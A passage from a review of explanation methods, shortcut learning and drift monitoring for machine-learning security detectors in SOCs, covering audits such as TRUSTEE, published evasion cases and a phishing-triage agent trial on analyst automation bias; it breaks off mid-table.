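In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025) apply explanation methods to detectors that represent a program as a graph of its possible execution paths. They warn that high fidelity can reflect overfitting to one graph, so they also measure whether explanations hold up when the graph changes slightly.

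It is also unclear how to remove a link from a graph. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) is about this question. If software deletes the record of a web server starting a command shell, the shell stays in the graph with nothing that started it. The removal test then measures how the detector responds to a history that could not have happened.

Dhanuka and Rastogi also found instability in their provenance graphs. The standard methods selected different links when the starting values changed slightly, especially where the logs recorded the same activity in several ways. Their evaluation covered a single attack on one machine.

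### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Data and detectors | Methods compared | Main test of faithfulness | Best at that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Android apps, PDFs, source code; four neural networks | LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, gradients, IG, LRP | Set top features to zero | IG, then LRP |
| Wei and colleagues | Network traffic; four neural networks, some with memory | xNIDS, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, IG, LRP | Set to zero, or replace with malicious values | xNIDS, then LRP |
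| Kalakoti and colleagues | SOC alerts; one LSTM | LIME, SHAP, IG, DeepLIFT | Correlate attributions with the effect of removing random sets | DeepLIFT |
| Shreekumar and colleagues | PDFs, phishing, Windows malware, two network datasets; XSEC and other neural networks | XSEC and nine others | Keep, insert or randomize top features | XSEC most often for keeping; occlusion for removal |

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result, and their results can disagree even when they use the same data. Warnecke and colleagues (2019) and Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) both used 135 features from about 10,000 PDFs, apparently the same collection, and both measured the overlap of top-ten lists. LIME scored 0.446 in the first study and 0.116 in the second, while LEMNA scored 0.304 and 0.381. The most likely causes of the disagreement are differences in the networks and in settings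 such as the number of altered copies, which a SOC would also have to choose.

Researchers also tend to find that their own method performs best. xNIDS came first in its own paper's comparison, but in the XSEC tests it took 7,200 seconds on the intrusion data, while XSEC took under five. Those data were sampled flow records, which may have given xNIDS little useful history.

The most consistent result is that LRP came second in both comparisons that included it. A SOC choosing a method should rerun the removal test on its own detector, with replacement values that make sense for its traffic.

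### Stable reasons that don't help

A self-explaining model can accurately report the features behind its output even when those features are poor evidence of an attack. In the intrusion data that Shreekumar and colleagues used, most benign flows have a minimum time to live of 31, while malicious flows often have a higher value, such as 254. The sender's system sets the initial value and each router lowers it by one, so it reflects how the machines were configured and connected.

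XSEC ranked the counter among its top three features for both a benign and a malicious example, while LIME ranked it 10th and 31st. Shreekumar and colleagues see the higher ranking as evidence for XSEC because the feature separates the classes well in this dataset, though they acknowledge it wouldn't everywhere. But LIME was explaining a different network, which may have relied on the counter less.

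XSEC's false alarms also included a benign flow with a counter value of 254, which the explanation listed as a reason. An engineer could learn from this that the detector needs different training data, but an analyst would see the same reason on every run and still not know whether the flow was an attack. An attacker who learned that the detector relies on the counter could change its starting value on their own machine.

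XSEC's stability score also covers only one trained model. Shreekumar and colleagues didn't test whether retraining the model on the same data would produce the same masks.

Readable names don't solve the problem either. *Traffic-CBM* (2026), a self-explaining classifier for encrypted traffic, bases its predictions on learned concepts such as timing. Tests that removed concepts in order of importance showed that a few of them dominate the predictions. For selected cases, the researchers also checked that the timing concept reflected real timing in the traffic, which its name alone doesn't establish.

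### Missing from the laboratory

None of these tests measured whether an analyst made a better decision. The Tallinn analysts chose five features but did not work with the explanations. PROVEX's dashboard for analysts was still a plan when Dhanuka and Rastogi published their results. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026), a framework for traffic classification, includes removal and stability tests as one component and expert judgment of whether the model's reasons make sense as another.

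The tests also used recorded data, usually with a far higher proportion of attacks than a SOC would see. Half of the Tallinn training and test cases were important alerts, and about half of the PDFs were malicious. The networks classified nearly all of them correctly, so the average scores mostly describe explanations of correct verdicts. In the example SOC, about 1,000 of the 1,010 daily alerts are false, so an analyst would spend almost the whole day reading explanations of incorrect verdicts.

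## What audits and deployed detectors have shown

A removal test can show that a detector relies on a feature such as the time-to-live counter, but someone still has to judge whether that feature is related to attacks. Auditors found that published detectors often relied on features that weren't. Evidence from live use is scarcer, and much of it describes what customers noticed, because vendors rarely publish their detectors' scores.

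### Right for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning occurs when a model scores well by relying on an accidental pattern in its dataset. If engineers record normal office traffic in March and stage their attacks in April, a model that receives the date can separate the two perfectly. In May, it will classify all traffic as an attack.

The usual test doesn't catch this kind of accidental pattern, because engineers test on data held back from the same dataset, which contains the pattern too. Some of these patterns are much harder to spot than a date. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of an optional timestamp in TCP packets, which in certain datasets can identify the mobile app that sent them.

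### How TRUSTEE extracts a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called TRUSTEE to look for shortcuts. It extracts a decision tree from a black-box model for an expert to read. The tool needs the training data and a way to get the model's verdicts, but no access to its internals. It works as follows:

1. Run the black box on the training data and use its verdicts as the labels.
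2. Draw a random sample of about 30% of the data and train a tree on part of it.
3. Find the cases in the rest of the sample where the tree and the black box disagree. Add them to the data again, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree that best matches the black box.
5. Cut that tree down to the few branches that cover the most cases, typically ten.
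6. Repeat all of this about ten times and output the tree that agrees most with the others.

The last step guards against an unrepresentative sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the tool 50 times without this step, a few of the trees agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time.

Step 5 makes the tree readable. One detector's full tree had 899 nodes, too many to check by eye. But keeping only the branches that cover the most cases would discard any branch for an attack that occurs ten times in a million events, so engineers have to balance the classes first.

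### Two trees that matched and still misled

One of the audited models is a neural network that reads the first 784 bytes of a network session and classifies it as VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, or other traffic. Its designers had reported at least 99.9% precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found). TRUSTEE reproduced all of the model's verdicts with a decision tree of three tests, each on a single byte.

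Jacobs and colleagues checked what those bytes represented. The non-VPN recordings all began with an Ethernet header, which holds the addresses machines use on a local network, while about 90% of the VPN recordings had none, so the same byte position held different data in the two formats. Byte 49 was the protocol number in most VPN recordings, nearly always 6 or 17, and part of a network card's address in the rest. The tree's first test was whether byte 49 was 17 or less, which separates the two recording formats and has nothing to do with VPNs.

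They then changed the three bytes in the VPN sessions to look like those of non-VPN sessions. If the tree had described the network correctly, the network would have misclassified every altered session. Instead, its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered larger blocks, to 0.856 for bytes 32 to 63 and to 0.398 for the first 128 bytes, where the network did about as well as random guessing. The network therefore did rely on accidental differences between the two classes in the opening bytes, but many such differences were available, and the tree included only three.

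The other case concerns Heartbleed, an encryption software flaw disclosed in 2014. An attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server fills out its reply with whatever lies next in its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used public dataset with 13 kinds of attack, and it recognized Heartbleed perfectly. The tree identified this attack by checking only whether the largest packet from the server was bigger than about 12,000 bytes.

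An oversized reply is a sensible sign of Heartbleed. But in the recordings, the attacker also kept connections open between messages, so the attack flows had unusually long total gaps between packets. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool and closed each connection after the leak. The forest missed all 1,000, even though the packets were about as large as before and so would still have triggered the tree's rule.

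Both trees agreed almost perfectly with their models on recorded traffic but gave wrong predictions once the traffic changed. High agreement is therefore a reason to test a tree's rules on altered traffic before relying on them. Jacobs and colleagues also make clear that finding a shortcut with the tool is evidence against a model, but failing to find one doesn't show that the model is sound.

### The time-to-live counter again

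The way CIC-IDS-2017 was built also explains why one detector, which reads the individual bits of packet headers, used the counter that puzzled the Oslo analysts. The dataset's attacks came from machines outside the network and its benign traffic from machines inside, so the counter showed which side a packet came from. With this information, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.999.

Jacobs and colleagues removed the counter and other prominent fields and retrained the detector on only the optional part of the TCP header. It still scored 0.990, by using other single bits that happened to differ between classes. On traffic from their own campus, labeled using Suricata alerts, the original detector's average F1 score was 0.282, and it recognized none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows. Suricata's labels also contain mistakes, but hardly enough to explain these results.

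If deleting a feature only makes the model rely on another accidental pattern, the data have to change. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes such a case. TRUSTEE's decision trees showed that several models relied on the time-to-live counter, and the researchers traced this to the flat layout of their campus network, where nearly all the benign machines produced the same value. After they collected new data, the next trees relied on the initial TCP window size. They changed the collection again and then saw no obvious shortcut.

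### How often researchers make these mistakes

In a January 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine models with F1 scores close to 1, drawn from eight networking papers. They judged none of the models credible and traced every failure to the training data. The team, which includes TRUSTEE's developers, chose the papers informally from those whose results it could reproduce, so this result is not an estimate for the whole field.

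Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) conducted a broader review in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Two reviewers checked each of 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten faults, and every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem. In 73%, the model had at least partly benefited from information it would not have in practice, such as training on files newer than the ones it was tested on. The team asked 135 of the papers' authors for their views, and the 49 who answered agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average.

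Shortcuts were clearly present in only 20% of the papers, but that figure is probably too low, because the reviewers often couldn't tell and marked the fault as unclear where nobody had tried to explain a model's decisions. Such explanations are often missing. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI for SOCs and found that 88% used approaches without explanations.

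Arp and colleagues also reran several experiments, including one with the features of DREBIN, the self-explaining Android detector. They first trained it on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, a mix that researchers easily end up with if they ignore where apps come from. Recall fell from 96.4% with this mix to 84.6% when both kinds of app came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because benign apps outnumbered malware ten to one. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognize the store. Because DREBIN's weights are readable, anyone who looked at the strongest signs could have seen the problem.

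*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a 2024 version of the paper, recounts a comparison between packet counting and Kitsune, an anomaly detector that computes 115 features for every packet and feeds them to a group of neural networks. On recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet, counting packets in ten-second windows worked better than Kitsune at low false-alarm rates. All the benign activity in the recording seemed to stop when the attack began, so a change in traffic volume was enough to detect it.

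### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets have the same faults. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) audited a dataset of 3.6 million flows from a test network of connected devices. A single machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one type of attack that reroutes other machines' traffic. The dataset's creators had also recorded each type of attack in its own time window. Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different sets of features and tested them on separate recordings. The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged with equal weight for attacks and benign traffic.

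| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, ports, application data and addresses | 88.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| The same without addresses | 88.1 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Behavior only (sizes, timing, TCP flags) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 90.6 |
| Behavior and timestamps | 99.3 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 90.6 |

The worst detectors have the highest scores in the table. LightGBM and the random forest are built from decision trees, which can learn a rule like "recorded between these two times". A linear model can't learn that kind of rule, and timestamps didn't improve its score.

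Removing the addresses made almost no difference, even though one machine sent nearly all the attacks. An auditor who found that machine and checked nothing else would have blamed the wrong feature. Removing ports and application data seemed to help, but each average covers only three random splits, whose results varied by six to eight points.

An average score can also hide a complete failure. Using behavior alone, all four models missed every flow of DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine keeps contacting its controller through the internet's name-lookup system. The accounts workstation that opened a connection at 3:14 a.m. was doing something similar. Beaconing made up only 0.2% of the attack flows, so missing all of it barely affected the average.

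Malware detectors can also learn features unrelated to malicious behavior, such as traces of packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and is used by both software companies and criminals. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network on six mixes of files, ran TRUSTEE on each, and inspected the bytes behind the top features by hand. They classed 85% to 90% of these features as traces of packing, file metadata or stray text, and the rest as malicious behavior. However, none of the six mixes contained unpacked malware. In the five that included unpacked benign files, any unpacked file was therefore harmless, and any model would have learned that. The sixth mix is stronger evidence because every file in it was packed, and the top features still had little to do with what the programs did. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*,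 Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) found in a small dataset that networks reading whole files relied heavily on the empty space that compilers leave between sections.

*SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi et al., 2025) found that most proposed classifiers had used old datasets in which some of the traffic wasn't encrypted. According to *ProtoTab* (2026), the accuracy of leading models fell by more than 20 percentage points in recent reassessments that controlled for leaks of this general kind. In phishing research, *PhreshPhish* (2025) reports that most public collections of phishing sites have either no separate test set or one that overlaps with the training data, and that several use test sets in which half the pages are phishing.

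### Watching a detector in use

An audit examines a model once, so a SOC also has to notice if a detector later stops working. The first thing to watch is the detector's input, because when a sensor fails, alerts drop just as they do on a quiet day. Comparing the machines that sent telemetry in the past 24 hours with the company's inventory shows which machines have not reported.

A sensor can also lose information while it appears to be working normally. On busy networks, it may keep only one packet in every N to save computing power. Pekár and colleagues warn that this inflates the measured gaps between packets and can hide short flows entirely. If the sensor keeps one packet in 100, it has a 95% chance of missing a five-packet flow. If network staff turn on sampling without telling the SOC, every timing feature suddenly changes.

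Missing values need to be counted separately, since software may fill them with zeros that look like real measurements. Tracking the share of missing values for each feature and sensor takes little effort and would reveal a broken log feed on the first day.

Alert volume is the easiest metric to monitor but among the hardest to interpret. A jump from 1,010 alerts a day to 3,000 could come from an attack or a software update, and a steady count can hide a drop in true alerts if false alerts rise by the same amount.

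Measuring accuracy directly requires labels, which arrive late. Early estimates of the share of alerts that are real attacks tend to be too low, because real attacks take longest to investigate. Suppose a detector raises 1,010 alerts in a day, and a week later analysts have closed 900 as harmless, confirmed four as attacks and left 106 open. Attacks make up 4 of the 904 resolved alerts, or 0.4%. If six of the open alerts also prove to be attacks, the final share is 1%. Arp and colleagues recommend waiting until labels have settled and checking a random sample by hand.

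### An index of change

Scores arrive at once and need no labels. The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, compares their current distribution with an earlier one:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i during a reference period, and qᵢ is the share now. Suppose 90% of last month's events had low scores, 9% had middling ones and 1% had high ones, and today the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%:

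- **Low:** (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 / 0.90) = 0.012
- **Middle:** (0.15 − 0.09) × ln(0.15 / 0.09) = 0.031
- **High:** (0.05 − 0.01) × ln(0.05 / 0.01) = 0.064

The total is 0.107. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift, so this one is worth checking.

At a million events a day, 40,000 more events now score high each day than before. An attacker scanning the whole network, a new backup program on every laptop, or a sensor that has started to fill gaps with zeros could each produce an index of exactly 0.107. Computing the index separately for each sensor and each feature helps narrow down the cause. If the whole shift comes from one sensor that was updated last night, that sensor is probably the cause.

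The index barely responds to attacks, the events that matter most. If ten more attack events a day moved from the low bin to the high one, doubling the number of attacks, the index would rise by about 0.00000001. A thousand such events would raise it by only 0.0001. A low index therefore doesn't indicate whether an intruder is present.

### Checking the alerts that analysts closed

A SOC can also estimate how many real attacks its analysts dismissed by having a second analyst properly investigate a random sample of closed alerts. The example detector raises about 30,000 alerts a month, of which about 300 are real. Suppose the second analyst reviews 300 closed alerts and finds no attacks.

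That result rules out little beyond the possibility that the first analysts wrongly closed every real alert. If they had, about 1% of the closed alerts would be attacks, and a random sample of 300 would still contain none about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that analysts dismiss fewer than a tenth of real attacks, the SOC would need about 3,000 reviews that found no missed attacks. Those reviews would take 3,750 hours at the 75 minutes that Prophet Security's respondents gave for a thorough investigation.

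A SOC can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely, such as among high-scoring alerts that somebody closed within seconds, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can also stage harmless attacks and count how many the detector flags and how many of those alerts analysts escalate. Staged attacks also test for misses below the alert threshold, which no sample of closed alerts can reveal, but only for the kinds of attack staged.

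### Detecting drift in single events

The stability index describes all events together. Two methods from malware research instead check whether each event resembles anything in the model's training data.

Limin Yang and colleagues published CADE in 2021. It trains a network to place events on a kind of map, where members of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. For a new event, it measures the distance d to the center of each class and compares it with the distances of that class's training examples:

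A = |d − median| / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances usually vary. CADE marks the event as drifting if A exceeds 3.5 for every class. If the typical distance within the nearest class is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.2, an event at a distance of 2.4 has A = 7 and counts as drifting.

CADE then explains the distance by comparing the new event with a typical training example from the nearest class. It looks for a small set of features that would bring the event much closer to that class if they took the example's values. For an event unlike any in the training data, this is more useful than explaining the classifier's verdict, because that verdict means little.

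Transcendent, which Barbero and colleagues published in 2022, instead asks how many known examples are as odd as the new one. Engineers set aside some labeled events for calibration. For a new event, the method computes

p = (calibration events in the predicted class that fit it as badly or worse) / (all calibration events in that class)

If 4 of 1,000 known malware files fit the malware class at least as badly as a new file does, its p-value is 0.004. Because this is below a threshold of 0.02 for that class, the system would withhold its verdict and set the file aside for a person to review.

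The main practical difficulty is the number of events set aside without a verdict. If the method set aside 1% of a million daily events, analysts would get 10,000 more cases a day, ten times their normal load. The semantic gap also remains, since neither method can determine whether an unfamiliar event is an attack.

DREAM, a successor published by Yiling He and colleagues in 2025, is meant to make the review more productive. It links drift in Android malware to named behaviors, such as stealing personal information. Analysts can correct both the behavior labels and the verdict, and the corrections go into retraining.

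Testing any of these methods requires files in date order, so that the model trains on older files and is tested on newer ones. Programs contain a compilation date, but in *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) found that it often disagrees with the date when a file first appeared on a scanning service. In the approximately 2.9 million Windows files they examined, the two dates disagreed roughly as often for benign files as for malicious ones. Attackers falsify compilation dates, but some ordinary build tools also replace them so that the same source code always produces an identical file. A detector that treats an odd date as a sign of malware may therefore be relying on another shortcut. Raff and Kapoor's models could spot clearly implausible dates, but none could put files in a useful chronological order.

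### Explanations in a working SOC

Field studies of explanation tools are rare. In a pilot reported in 2022, Megan Nyre-Yu and colleagues placed such tools in a working SOC and recorded in the background how analysts used them, which avoids the main weakness of interviews. The analysts didn't use the explanations much, and their decisions didn't become more accurate.

That result is sobering, given how many interviewees said they wanted explanations. But the pilot was small and took place in one organization, and even good explanations can't improve decisions if people don't open them. Nyre-Yu and colleagues thought the tools had to fit analysts' existing workflows better. Reading an extra panel takes time on every alert, and most alerts are false.

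*LLMs in the SOC*, a 2025 study by Ronal Singh and colleagues, analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. In most queries, analysts asked about the meaning of raw telemetry, such as an unfamiliar command, or the wording of a report. They asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

The queries fit what analysts said in interviews about wanting to understand the event. Analysts may also want to know how a detector works, and the queries can't rule this out, because a general-purpose assistant would have no access to the detector's score or features. A query log also doesn't show whether an answer was correct or what the analyst did with it.

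### Faults that reached customers

In July 2019, Skylight Cyber, an outside security firm, showed that CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus program built around a learned model, relied on a shortcut. By reverse engineering the product, the firm found that it strongly favored text from a particular video game. The firm added that text to the end of 384 malicious files, which left the malware working as before, and the product passed close to 90% of them. Customers had no way to notice the fault, since a file that passes raises no alert. Cylance announced a fix within days.

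People notice false alarms sooner. On 22 April 2025, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service began treating legitimate messages with Adobe links as spam. Administrators saw warnings that users had clicked dangerous links, but no reason they could check. The news site BleepingComputer reported that about two days later, Microsoft said it had fixed the problem and blamed a machine-learning model that had flagged the messages as too similar to spam. Microsoft gave much the same explanation for a fault that began on 25 April and sent mail from Gmail accounts to junk folders.

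Some people tried to check the Adobe links themselves. ANY.RUN, which runs an online service for opening suspicious files safely, reported a surge in Adobe document links that week and connected it to false warnings from Microsoft's security software. Users of its free plan, whose uploads are public by default, had exposed more than a thousand documents containing company data. An explanation such as "this link resembles a recent spam campaign" might not have stopped them, but a warning without one left them few other ways to check the links.

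Monitoring the service as a whole could easily have missed the Adobe fault. If Adobe messages were one in a thousand and all of them moved from the lowest score bin to the highest, the stability index in the earlier example would rise by only 0.0001. Tracking scores separately for each large sender would have shown the jump within hours. Microsoft has not published the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers saw the jump before customers complained.

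"Similar to spam" is also too vague to identify a cause. The description would fit whether the model had learned a shortcut, Microsoft had just retrained it, or a real spam campaign had imitated Adobe. Only someone with the model versions and stored inputs could tell which had happened.

Nobody can use cases like these to estimate how often detectors fail, because companies seldom disclose how many messages a fault affected or how many the filter handled correctly in the same period. The published cases also overrepresent faults that block something people want, because the people affected complain.

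## Experiments on how explanations change analysts' decisions

Researchers have run few controlled experiments on explanations with security analysts, and most of those experiments changed several things at once. In the most informative one, a Microsoft trial, analysts missed far more attacks when an AI agent wrongly cleared an email and gave a plausible reason. Whenever the agent gave a verdict, it also gave a reason, so it is unclear whether the reason contributed to those misses.

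### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that decides whether suspicious emails reported by employees are malicious and writes a short rationale for each decision. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst triaged 25 emails:

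- **Control (52 analysts):** the emails came in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts):** the emails that the agent called malicious came first. Analysts saw the agent's verdict and could read its rationale.
- **Blind (59 analysts):** the emails came in the same kind of order as for the aware group, but without verdicts, rationales or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors by marking one harmless email "malicious" and one malicious email "not malicious" in each queue. The wrongly cleared emails got rationales that suited harmless emails of the same kind. For example, a phishing message that imitated Microsoft 365 got the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

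Each analyst judged five malicious emails and 20 harmless ones. Bono told the aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. These rates reflected the errors planted in the agent's verdicts. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

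### A shorter queue explains most of the speed

The aware group found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, but no analyst in the trial worked through the queue that this figure assumes. Aware analysts triaged all 25 emails, and Bono then counted only the ones that the agent had flagged, as if the rest had been hidden. The product does close emails that it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst.

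Most of the gain comes from that filtering. About 12 of every 100 emails in the original set were malicious, so a perfect filter would let an analyst read 12 emails instead of 100. Bono used the blind group to separate the two effects, and attributes 83% of the gain to queue handling and 17% to the verdicts and rationales together. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the overall gain falls to 3.1 times.

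Bono also reports a 77% improvement in F1 score, again assuming that the cleared emails are hidden. Precision rose from 42% to 100%, but this was guaranteed because the agent had flagged no harmless emails in the original set for analysts to confirm by mistake. The agent alone would have caught every malicious email in that set, but aware analysts overruled 12% of its correct warnings, so human review made detection worse on these emails.

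With an agent that catches only 80% of malicious emails, the aware group's recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a drop of four percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the gain in speed doesn't reduce protection. The trial is too small to support that conclusion, because it can't rule out a considerably larger drop.

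Aware analysts also spent 53% longer on each malicious email than on each of the others, about 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals for 25 emails only if they are minutes.) Bono thinks analysts used the agent to decide where to focus. But the aware group saw most of its malicious emails first, while it was still getting used to the task, which could also explain the extra time. The blind group saw the emails in the same order, so its times would help distinguish the two explanations, but Bono doesn't report them.

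### When the agent clears an attack

The table shows how analysts responded to each kind of verdict and how a control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | What analysts did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Called the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Called the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
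| "Malicious", wrong | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence of automation bias in a security task. About 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed the attack that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with about 9 of the 52 in the control group. The difference has a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 percentage points.

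Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts were not accepting them automatically. But each analyst saw only one such verdict, and the same rough calculation gives a margin of 19 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The control group called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, so "not malicious" verdicts may have changed more decisions because they contradicted what analysts were inclined to think.

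The order of the emails could account for part of the 29-point difference. Analysts in the aware group reached the wrongly cleared attack among 19 harmless emails, after all the flagged ones, and may have relaxed by then, whereas the control group could reach it at any point in the queue. The blind group's miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but Bono leaves that group out of these results.

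The trial can't isolate the effect of the rationale either. The verdict appeared on the main screen, while the rationale was in a text file with the email's other evidence, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it. If few did, the verdict alone probably caused most of the misses, but if most did, the borrowed rationales may have persuaded analysts to stop looking.

Borrowed rationales may also differ from the ones an agent writes when it makes a real mistake. In one genuine rationale, for a harmless newsletter, the agent noted that the sender was new and its domain's reputation was unknown. A similar remark about a wrongly cleared attack might have alerted a careful reader.

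### Should analysts review cleared emails?

Bono infers that analysts should not review the emails an agent clears, because the analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway. The results don't support that reason. Aware analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared, and the control group caught 83% of such attacks.

The time analysts would spend reviewing cleared emails is a better argument for hiding them. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, to an agent with 80% precision and recall. Bono considers those figures close to Microsoft's measurements. The agent flags 120 emails, 96 of them correctly, and clears 880, including 24 malicious ones. The next table applies the trial's rates and times to those 880 emails.

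| What the SOC does with cleared emails | Attacks found, out of 24 | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows them with verdict and rationale | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Shows them without either | 20 | 300 | 35 |

Finding an attack among the flagged emails takes about four minutes. Reviewing all the emails takes about two hours for each additional attack found, not counting time spent on false alarms. Two hours may be too long to spend catching a crude mass mailing, but it is worth spending to catch a message that would have tricked the finance department into paying a fake invoice.

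Hiding every cleared email also keeps the SOC from knowing how often the agent misses attacks. If attackers discover a style of message that the agent always clears, the only change analysts will see is fewer emails.

Blind sampling avoids this problem with modest extra work. The SOC picks some cleared emails at random, mixes them with flagged ones, removes all verdicts and rationales, and gives them to analysts who don't know which are which. Without the mixing, analysts could recognize the cleared emails because they would be the only unlabeled ones in the queue. A sample of 100 cleared emails would take about four hours to review and would contain two or three attacks. Analysts would find about two of them, but would also wrongly call about 34 harmless emails malicious, so an expert would have to check every email they called malicious. Most of the attacks the agent missed would still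 go unnoticed, but over a few months the SOC could measure the agent's miss rate and see whether it was rising.

The reviewers need to be people the agent hasn't already influenced. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a working SOC. The analysts had used the assistant's reasoning, so they could not judge its accuracy independently, and the researchers suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets.

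### Four displays and no baseline

The Microsoft trial used only one form of explanation. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who each triaged 16 simulated alerts with an AI recommendation, four alerts per display:

- **Confidence:** bars and shading showed how likely the AI considered its answer.
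- **Written rationale:** two or three sentences gave an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion.
- **Counterfactual:** a panel stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list. Some alerts had sliders for testing other values.
- **Hybrid:** a confidence bar came with a rationale that participants could choose to open.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
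|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Decisions were significantly more accurate with the hybrid and counterfactual displays than with the other two. The difference between the hybrid and the counterfactual was about four decisions out of 96 per display, which was not significant. The hybrid's top score is surprising because it combined the two displays that did worst alone. People may read a rationale more carefully when they choose to open it, but the study did not test this.

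Every display included some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the four is better or worse than no explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendation was wrong. If it was usually right, participants could have raised their accuracy just by agreeing with it more often.

Rajhans's measure of "trust calibration" doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from a questionnaire on which a higher score means more trust, whereas well-calibrated trust would be high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong. Rajhans also describes the hybrid's reversals as justified but counts any change of mind, including changes from right to wrong. Rajhans presents the results as preliminary and reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, but doesn't give separate accuracy figures for students and analysts.

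Small samples and self-reports are common in this field. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), for example, had 15 participants and left measuring their behavior to future work.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that explained alerts by showing evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending one. Among 13 people who were not SOC analysts, classification accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time taken fell by 24%. The assistant also selected which information about the alert to show, so the improvement could have come from that selection rather than the explanations.

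### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

The experiment that best isolates the effect of explanations comes from online fraud detection. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations with the three professional analysts who reviewed card payments for an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved low-risk payments and rejected high-risk ones, and the analysts reviewed the rest. They could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

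The researchers compared seven conditions, with 500 real transactions in each. Three used established explanation methods: LIME and two methods for tree-based models. Two were placebos that showed either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an IP address.

They measured results in money as well as accuracy:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue available from perfect decisions

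A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the payment's value, and a blocked legitimate payment as 0.8 times.

| What analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Regret | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 79.2 | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| Transaction and score | 51.3 | 8.9% | 49.3% |
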